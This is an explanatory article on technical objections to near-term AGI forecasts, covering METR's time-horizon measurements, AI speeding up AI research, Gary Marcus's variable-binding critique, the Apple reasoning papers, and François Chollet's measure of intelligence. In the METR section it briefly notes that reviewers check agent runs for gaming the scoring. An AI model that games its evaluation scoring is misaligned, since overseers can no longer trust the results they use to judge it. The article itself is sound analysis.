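# Technical objections to near-term AGI forecasts: Marcus, Chollet, LeCun, Bostrom and others

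## What forecasts of near-term AGI claim and how they are made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks, unlike a system that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Some researchers and forecasters expect it within a few years. Their main evidence is that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has been doubling every few months. They also say that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which would bring AGI even sooner.

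The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the software engineer François Chollet and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun are known for disputing such forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, instead takes short timelines seriously and stresses how uncertain any date is. Readers often confuse three claims made in these disputes: that today's methods lack something, that AGI is therefore far off, and that forecasters are overconfident. None of the three implies another. Someone might find what is missing next year, and a forecaster can be overconfident about a date that turns out to be right.

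### Three definitions of AGI

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they define AGI differently. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, quotes a common economic definition in its *ARC-AGI Series*: "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work". Read literally, this covers nursing and plumbing as well as accountancy, so meeting it would require robots too, unless the forecaster counts only work done at a computer.

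A second definition of AGI is a system that matches humans on most cognitive tasks, with no physical abilities required. This is the ordinary sense of the term, but it does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or with an expert in each field, or how many tasks count as "most".

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. ARC Prize therefore uses "AGI" only for a system that learns as efficiently as a human. On this view, a long list of skills is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to do well at any task chosen in advance.

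The choice of definition can move the date by years in either direction. A company that trained a system separately for each occupation might automate most paid work while the system remained a poor learner, and then economic AGI would arrive first. Results from late 2026 suggest the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third of Chollet's tests. But when the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A forecast tied to ARC-AGI-3 would therefore already have been met, while one tied to office work would not, although a near-perfect score on one test of learning is not human learning efficiency in general.

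### How current systems work

Most near-term AGI forecasts concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and computer code through the network, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the values to reduce the error. The error falls fairly regularly as developers use more data, more computing power and larger networks, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

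Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. A reasoning model goes through one more stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to work through intermediate steps before answering. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This requires a reliable check that is easy to run, which exists for mathematics and programming but not for most other work.

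An agent is a model running in a loop. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model a description of the task, carries out whatever command the model produces (such as opening a file or running a test), feeds back the result, and repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and its harness. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for five models run on the same tasks under two sets of evaluation software. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under one set than the other.

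### Timelines as probability distributions

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A complete timeline gives the probability that AGI will arrive by each date, such as the end of 2028 or 2035, and leaves some probability that it won't arrive this century. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

The median alone leaves out most of a forecast. Suppose two people both have a median of 2035. The first gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 95% chance by 2045. The second gives it a 25% chance by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance of not arriving this century. Despite sharing a median, the second person thinks AGI is five times as likely as the first does to arrive in the next two years. A charge of overconfidence is about the width of the distribution, which the median doesn't show.

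A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, shows why a full distribution is useful once results come in. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. As Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks METR estimated roughly 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. By November the best figure was about a working week. Her median was too low, but this figure was close to her 80th percentile, so she had given a result at least that high about a one in five chance.

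### How METR measures time horizons

Cotra was forecasting a quantity that METR invented, and the case for short timelines relies on it more than on any other measurement. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as the AI publication Transformer notes in *Against the METR graph*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which has four steps.

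METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

Second, METR runs the AI agent on the same tasks, six times each according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running account of the method. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cases where the agent gamed the scoring.

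Third, METR fits a curve to the results. Agents generally do worse on longer tasks, and a logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S, describes the decline. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off. At $t = H$ the formula gives exactly one half, so $H$ is the 50% time horizon. Take an agent with $H$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 1. It should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and on 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only a quarter of its 50% horizon, and with a gentler slope the gap would be wider. The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to the size of this gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A 50% horizon marks the length at which an agent fails every other time, which is rarely good enough for unsupervised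 work.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date. If the points fall near a straight line, growth is exponential and the slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. They calculated that if the trend continued and also applied to real software work, within five years AI would automate many tasks that take a person a month.

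The name is misleading, because the two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the code would be faster.

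The doubling time depends on which years and tasks are included in the fit. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time stayed at 196 days for the trend since 2019, but fell from 165 to 131 days for the trend since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for the trend since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, and described progress as somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

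By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the task collection to measure reliably, and METR warned against relying on measurements above 16 hours. On 20 November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That fits the earlier figures reasonably well, since the record in mid-January was about five hours, and going from five hours to forty in ten months takes three doublings.

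METR's doubling time appears more reliable than the time horizons themselves. Both depend on how long tasks take people, which is uncertain because timing people on long tasks is very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks at more than a million dollars. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January collection and estimated the rest, and most of the human times in the November collection are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.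 The check did not test whether METR happened to assign stronger people to harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

The statistical reanalysis *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in task length therefore does not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

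### From the trend to a date

If today's horizon is $H_0$ and the trend doubles it every $D$ months, it reaches length $T$ after $D \times \log_2(T/H_0)$ months. With a working week of 40 hours and a working month of 167, a month-long task is 2.1 doublings away. The table counts from 20 November 2026 and gives dates for both the current doubling time and the original one of seven months. Its 80% row assumes a curve with $\beta$ = 1, which adds two doublings.

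| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task, 50% success | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One-month task, 80% success | 4.1 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| One-year task, 50% success | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |

The choice of doubling rate shifts the forecast date by only seven months for the nearest target but by about twenty for the farthest, because the difference in doubling time adds up with each remaining doubling. An error in the starting point has a smaller effect. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than 40 hours, every date would slip by 1.2 doublings, or between four and eight months.

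The slower column matters because the fast trend may not last. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, takes this trend as a sign of AGI in about three years (its median), but predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027. This is because developers had been raising the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep multiplying once it is large. As of November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared.

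To get a date for AGI from these dates, a forecaster still has to decide what length of task an AI must complete, and how reliably, to count as AGI. That length could be a month or a career.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The table assumes a constant doubling time. The second step in the case for short timelines is to argue that the doubling time will shrink. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and AI already does part of this work. Faster research produces better models sooner, and those models take over more of the work. If this loop is strong enough, progress is faster than exponential. The full form of the loop, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help, is called recursive self-improvement.

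Until recently, the claim that AI is speeding up AI research was mostly speculation. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is also confident that faster growth in computing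 power does not explain the acceleration.

The estimate depends heavily on method and data. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR says this last drop may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

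A small experiment offers similar evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups had AI help, so the speed-up over working without AI may well be larger. But the task was scored by how fast the script ran, and few research problems can be scored so simply.

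Does a twofold speed-up lead to a runaway? That depends on the part of the work that AI cannot hasten, such as waiting for a long training run to finish. If AI multiplies the speed of a share $s$ of the work by $k$, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

The room for further gains after an overall speedup of two depends on how much of the work AI does. If AI has made half of the work instantaneous, no further gain is possible until it takes on the other half. If it does 80% of the work 2.7 times as fast, speeding up that same share could raise the overall factor towards five. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

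In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which research at Anthropic is close to fully automated by the end of 2027. METR is more reserved about present ability. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and, in its November summary (METR, 2026), called the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

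### The premises a critic can deny

The case for short timelines needs four premises. The simplest is that the trend will continue. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It sets aside a logistic curve, which would eventually flatten, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But it concedes that the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. The measurements therefore show that AI has not yet reached a plateau, but they can't rule out one above the present range.

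A critic can accept the trend but deny that it tracks general ability. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields METR has found similar exponential growth from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundred times shorter but grows equally fast, the field is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the current rate and almost four at the old one. But equal growth is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. METR's November update included a few tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. When asked to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to use, the models produced none that the staff considered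 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Marcus, Chollet and LeCun mainly dispute a third premise, that no ingredient is missing. Extending a curve to AGI assumes that whatever has driven progress so far will be enough to get there. Candidates for the missing piece include reliable performance on cases unlike the training data, learning from a handful of examples, an internal model of how the world responds to an action, and the ability to keep learning after deployment. A rising time horizon does not show that AI systems have all of these. METR's tasks are self-contained by design and require no knowledge built up over previous weeks of work, so a system that never learned anything lasting could still reach longer time horizons. To get a date from this objection, a critic also has to say how long the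 missing piece will take to find, and why AI systems that already assist research won't help find it.

The last premise is that ability on tests carries over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons in the companies' data were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam lists replies he has encountered, which are that the index behind the extrapolation may be poor, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the employees' requests may have been impossible for anyone. If real-world horizons grew as fast as tested ones, a 41-fold gap would amount to a delay of about nineteen months. Naam found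 that real-world horizons grew far more slowly than tested ones in OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026.

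## Gary Marcus: failures outside the training data and the case for symbols

Since the 1990s Marcus has argued that neural networks do well only on cases that resemble their training data. In his view, nothing in such a network ensures that a rule learned from some examples will extend to all the others. He first directed this argument against a theory of the human mind and made no forecast about AGI. The early work still matters because it derives the failure from the training equations, so anyone can check whether the derivation applies to today's models.

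### Variable binding

A variable is a placeholder, such as the $x$ in $y = x + 2$. Binding a variable means giving it a particular value, such as 7. Anyone who can bind variables can apply a rule to a value they have never seen before. For example, an English speaker who hears the invented verb "to blick" knows at once that a person doing it is blicking. Computers bind variables by storing values in memory registers. An instruction to copy a register works on any pattern of bits, including one that has never occurred before.

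Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that people have some equivalent of this machinery and that the neural network models then popular in psychology did not. Those models reflected eliminative connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can explain thought without symbols or rules. A rival school, implementational connectionism, asks how a network could carry out operations on symbols. Marcus did not object to that school and said explicitly that neural networks and variables are compatible.

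In *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, first published in 2001, Marcus argued that a system must keep variables distinct from their values, represent relations between variables, bind a value to a variable, and apply an operation to any value. It must also be able to learn such relations from examples, which he thought the popular networks failed to do.

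### The network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus's main example is a small puzzle. Given the first four rows below, what belongs in the last?

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Nearly everyone Marcus asked said 1111. They had inferred the identity function, $f(x) = x$. A network with one input unit and one output unit per digit generally answers 1110. The four training examples all end in 0, so they are even when read as binary numbers, while the test number is odd.

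The reason lies in backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how much to adjust each connection during training. For the connection from unit $i$ to output unit $j$, the change in strength is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \,(t_j - y_j)\, y_j (1 - y_j)\, a_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t_j$ is the correct output, $y_j$ is the network's actual output and $a_i$ is the activity of the sending unit. The same factor $a_i$ appears in the rule for connections that leave an input unit. In the puzzle, the last input digit is 0 in every training example, so $a_i$ is zero, the whole product is zero, and those connections keep their random starting values. The network learns nothing about what a 1 in that position means.

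A separate problem on the output side is that the formula for output $j$ contains no term for the correct value or activity of any other output. Teaching the first three outputs to copy therefore does not change the connections that feed the fourth. The fourth output's correct value is 0 in every training example, so training pushes it towards 0 whatever the input. Adding a layer of units between input and output lets the outputs influence one another slightly, but the network must still learn the last step separately for each output.

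In the 1998 experiment Marcus used ten digits instead of four. A network trained on all 1,024 possible patterns copied them perfectly. One trained only on the even numbers did not generalize to the odd ones, and changing the learning rate, the number of units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. Marcus considered the network's inference mathematically sound, because a final 1 had a probability of zero in its training data, but people make a different inference.

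Marcus also tested whether the network failed because, unlike a person, it had never seen a 1 in the final position. He trained a network on two tasks, copying digits and inverting them (turning each 1 into a 0 and the reverse). The training covered inverting all sixteen four-digit patterns but copying only the even ones. The network still failed to copy 1111, although it had seen many final 1s in the inversion task. He also found that a network trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", even after training on sentences about bees sniffing blickets.

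The psychologist Jeffrey Elman, who had designed the network in the word experiment, replied with a case where the network did generalize. Marcus answered that Elman had chosen a different kind of problem, in which a new input doesn't need a new output. He also pointed out that some networks do copy correctly. If a single unit represents a whole number by its level of activity, one connection of strength 1 can copy any number. The failure therefore depends on how a network represents its inputs and how it learns, and is not a property of neural networks in general.

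### Whether the derivation covers language models

In 1998, Marcus defined an input as outside the training space if it contains a feature that never appeared in training, such as a 1 in the last position. In his word experiment, every word had its own unit, so a new word was always outside. LLMs instead split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces, and the common pieces have all appeared many times in training. A new word made of familiar pieces is therefore inside the training space by Marcus's definition.

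The network design has changed too. Current LLMs are mostly transformers, which apply the same set of connections at every position in a text. Their attention mechanism can carry information from an earlier word to the position where the model predicts the next one, which comes close to a copy instruction. Current models easily complete "a blicket is a".

The 1998 result still holds for the networks it describes, but it can't show that an LLM will fail. That leaves a looser claim that only tests of actual models can settle: performance drops when a problem differs from the training data in ways a person would barely notice.

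### The infant experiments and their replications

Marcus also needed evidence that people do have machinery for variables. In 1999 he and three colleagues published experiments with seven-month-old infants, and the result became a textbook finding. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences in one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The infants then heard new syllables, some in the familiar pattern ("wo fe wo" for the ABA group) and some in the other ("wo fe fe"). The researchers measured how long each infant looked towards a flashing light while the sounds played.

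In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern, by 40% on average. Two further experiments gave similar results. One of them compared AAB with ABB, so that both patterns contained an immediate repetition. Because every test syllable was new, the infants could not have relied on memory of which syllable tends to follow which. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn abstract rules with variables.

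Dozens of later studies reported the same ability (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026, *ManyBabies 3*), and a meta-analysis of 91 studies found a significant average effect, though much smaller than in 1999. But large replications have not found the effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the procedure with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, and found no difference in looking time. Visser and colleagues then analysed data from 650 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, using new recordings suited to many languages. The infants looked equally long at both patterns, and the data were about thirty times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?*, tested some of the same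 infants again six months later and found no evidence of rule learning at either age.

Infants may still have the ability even if looking times fail to reveal it, and Visser and colleagues mention follow-up projects that measure pupil size and brain activity instead. They also note that several researchers had built neural networks that reproduced the 1999 results, so even a reliable effect would not have shown that infants use symbols. The failed replications do not affect the argument about networks, and adults clearly generalize rules to new words. But the failed replications do weaken the idea that the machinery is present from early infancy. If children acquire it later, from experience, it is more plausible that a network could acquire it through training.

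### From weak generalization to a neurosymbolic programme

Marcus later applied this critique of psychological models to AI. He starts from the premise that a network performs well only near its training data. No training set covers every unusual situation, so a deployed system will eventually encounter one it handles badly, and its users can't predict which one. The system is therefore unreliable even if its average score is high.

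Marcus sees hallucination, the confident statement of something false, as another case of the same weakness. An LLM stores facts across all its connections, as tendencies to produce some words after others, rather than in a separate record for each person or event. If asked where an obscure chemist was born, it may name a town where chemists of that kind are often born, because it has never firmly bound "birthplace" to a value for that person.

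Marcus proposes neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, programs or databases. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called for these systems to have large stores of explicit knowledge, ways to reason over it, and internal models of the situation at hand. The network would interpret language and images, and the symbolic part would keep track of facts and apply rules consistently.

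Each step of this argument can fail separately. Developers might reduce errors by widening the training data, without changing how the network generalizes. A model might also hallucinate less because it has learned to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, without any symbolic component. Even if symbols are necessary, engineers may not have to build them in.

### Apple's altered arithmetic problems

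Critics of LLMs have relied heavily on two papers from Apple. One of them, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates whose names and numbers could vary. It tested 25 models on 50 versions of each question. Other versions added clauses that made the problem longer, or one clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer.

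In one question of the last kind, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
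|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason logically. Their tests with new names and numbers are the closest counterpart to Marcus's odd numbers, because the rule stays the same while the values change, but they also provide the weakest evidence. A model that can solve 85% of such problems can score up to about seven points higher or lower by chance on a set of 100, so Phi-3-mini's fall from 85.0% to 80.7% may be due to chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) challenged this part of the paper on statistical grounds in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Mirzadeh and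 colleagues defend their test but concede in an appendix that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

The irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, which luck can't explain. For most models, seeing eight worked solutions to the same question beforehand hardly helped. The drop may have a milder explanation than a failure to reason, though. School problems rarely contain useless information, so a reader may reasonably assume that every clause matters. In one of the paper's examples, a customer buys loaves and muffins, plans to donate some of each, and asks how much more the loaves cost. It isn't obvious that the donated items should count. The paper reports no test of schoolchildren on the altered questions, so nobody knows how many points people would lose.

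The losses also shrank as models improved. The irrelevant clause lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 63 points, but the score of o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, fell by only 15. That model also did slightly better with two extra clauses than without them. People still commonly cite the paper, as the blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* observes, but the weakness it found was in models from 2024 and earlier.

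### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

The second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to write out every move, and a program checked the moves.

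On easy puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better, while reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help, which counts against the claim that they can apply a rule to arbitrary cases.

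Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus. His main objections were that some answers were too long for the models to write out and that some river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A tower of $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. Even at five tokens a move, the list would run to more than 160,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. Some outputs included an explicit statement that the list was being cut short. Six or more pairs cannot cross the river under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted the models' answers as failures.

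The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and the results on those puzzles are invalid. Output limits explain the failures only on the largest towers. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already fallen to about zero at ten disks, where the solution takes 1,023 moves and fits easily within the limit. Occasional slips may account for much of that drop. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has only a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without an error, and a person working by hand would probably do no better.

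Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle instead of a list of moves, and in a preliminary test they succeeded with 15 disks. This partly supports Marcus, because the task became easy once a program handled the part that has to be exact. But a correct program for any number of disks is a rule with a variable in it, and the LLM wrote one without anyone having to design a new kind of network.

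### AlexNot: a program without a neural network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) describe AlexNot, a symbolic system they built without a neural network. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, the second of Chollet's tests, in which each puzzle contains a few example pairs of coloured grids and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces all the examples. It starts with simple candidates, changes and recombines the better ones over many rounds, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to choose where to search next.

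AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, about the same share as the top three entries in the 2025 contest solved of the private ones. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger put this at less than a five-thousandth of the other entries' cost. They then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they report is more than either system scored alone. The 13.33% and 31.53% scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the gain over AlexNot.

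The result supports a modest version of Marcus's proposal. Symbolic search solves some puzzles that a neural system misses, and it uses very little compute. But Case and Danger pooled the answers of two separate solvers, AlexNot and NVARC, which is far from building a single system that reasons with symbols about what it perceives. AlexNot's pattern detectors also encode ideas that people chose for this sort of puzzle. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

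### Marcus on GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a different harness. ARC Prize reported that Astra kept compact notes on each game. In one game it recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and what each control did. ARC Prize called this the most precise symbolic model of a new environment it had seen.

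Marcus (2026) responded the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He wrote that he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds and uses them. He called the system impressive but denied that success on these tests proves AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability was, which nobody yet knew, and he regretted that so little was known about how Astra works. He described his whole response as very tentative.

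Notes like Astra's look like variable binding. They attach a value to a label, such as a length to a particular mechanism, and a later note can replace the value. Astra did some of its best work with explicit symbols, as we would expect if flexible reasoning requires them, so the result supports Marcus's diagnosis.

It counts against his account of what training can produce. In 1998 he argued that networks trained in the usual way would not learn to operate on variables, and he later concluded that AI needs a hybrid design. If Astra is an LLM that learned to build symbolic models during training, then the usual methods were enough, at least in this setting. If OpenAI instead built in symbolic machinery that it hasn't disclosed, the argument for a hybrid design would still hold. Marcus might also count the harness as the symbolic half of a hybrid, since it raised the score from 63% to 99%.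 But developers already run LLMs inside harnesses, so using one doesn't require a new kind of AI.

Marcus set a stricter standard in 1998 than he does in his post. He wrote that to show that a network implements symbol manipulation, one has to find a systematic match with a symbolic system in both its predictions and its internal states. Researchers could test Astra's predictions by making fifty versions of each game with different colours, sizes and lengths, much as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with arithmetic. A system that binds variables should do equally well on all of them. Researchers could test Astra's internal states by changing an entry in its notes in the middle of a game. If its next moves follow the altered entry, the notes are guiding its play; otherwise, they only describe decisions it makes in some other way. The posts that Marcus quotes report neither test.

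Without such tests, the theory is hard to refute, because Marcus can attribute a network's failures to a lack of symbols and its successes to their presence. A system that generalized broadly without symbols would refute him, but almost any system can seem to contain some. He noted in 1998 that even a single unit that responds only to the word "cat" serves as a symbol. But he thought the networks of that time lacked operations that work on every value of a variable, which is what a robustness test would measure.

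Being proved right about symbols would also weaken Marcus's case against near-term AGI, since by his own account OpenAI has now supplied at least some of what he thought was missing. To argue that AGI is still far off, he would need to show that Astra's symbolic models fail outside small games with fixed rules, and that more training of the same kind won't fix this.

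## François Chollet: intelligence as efficient learning, and the ARC tests

In 2019, Chollet began the series of tests that includes the small games in which GPT-6 Astra kept its symbolic notes. He wanted to measure the ability to work out an unfamiliar problem from very little information, which he thought AI lacked. His argument depends only on how much help a system needs before it can do something new, not on whether it uses symbols.

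### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, and expressed this as a formula with three quantities. Priors are what the system already knows about a task. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training examples, and it is zero if whatever solves the examples also solves every later case.

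In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\omega_T$ is the value the examiner gives it, and $\theta_T$ is the skill level the system must reach. $C$ is one possible course of training for the task, and $p_C$ is its probability. The final fraction is generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. In words, intelligence is a system's average ability, over many tasks that differ from its training, to reach a given skill level from little prior knowledge and little data.

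Chollet measures all three quantities relative to the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. If that program is 100 bits long, and getting to it from the shortest program that fits the training examples takes another 30 bits, the generalization difficulty is 0.3. If two systems reach the same skill on this task, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that one gets half the score.

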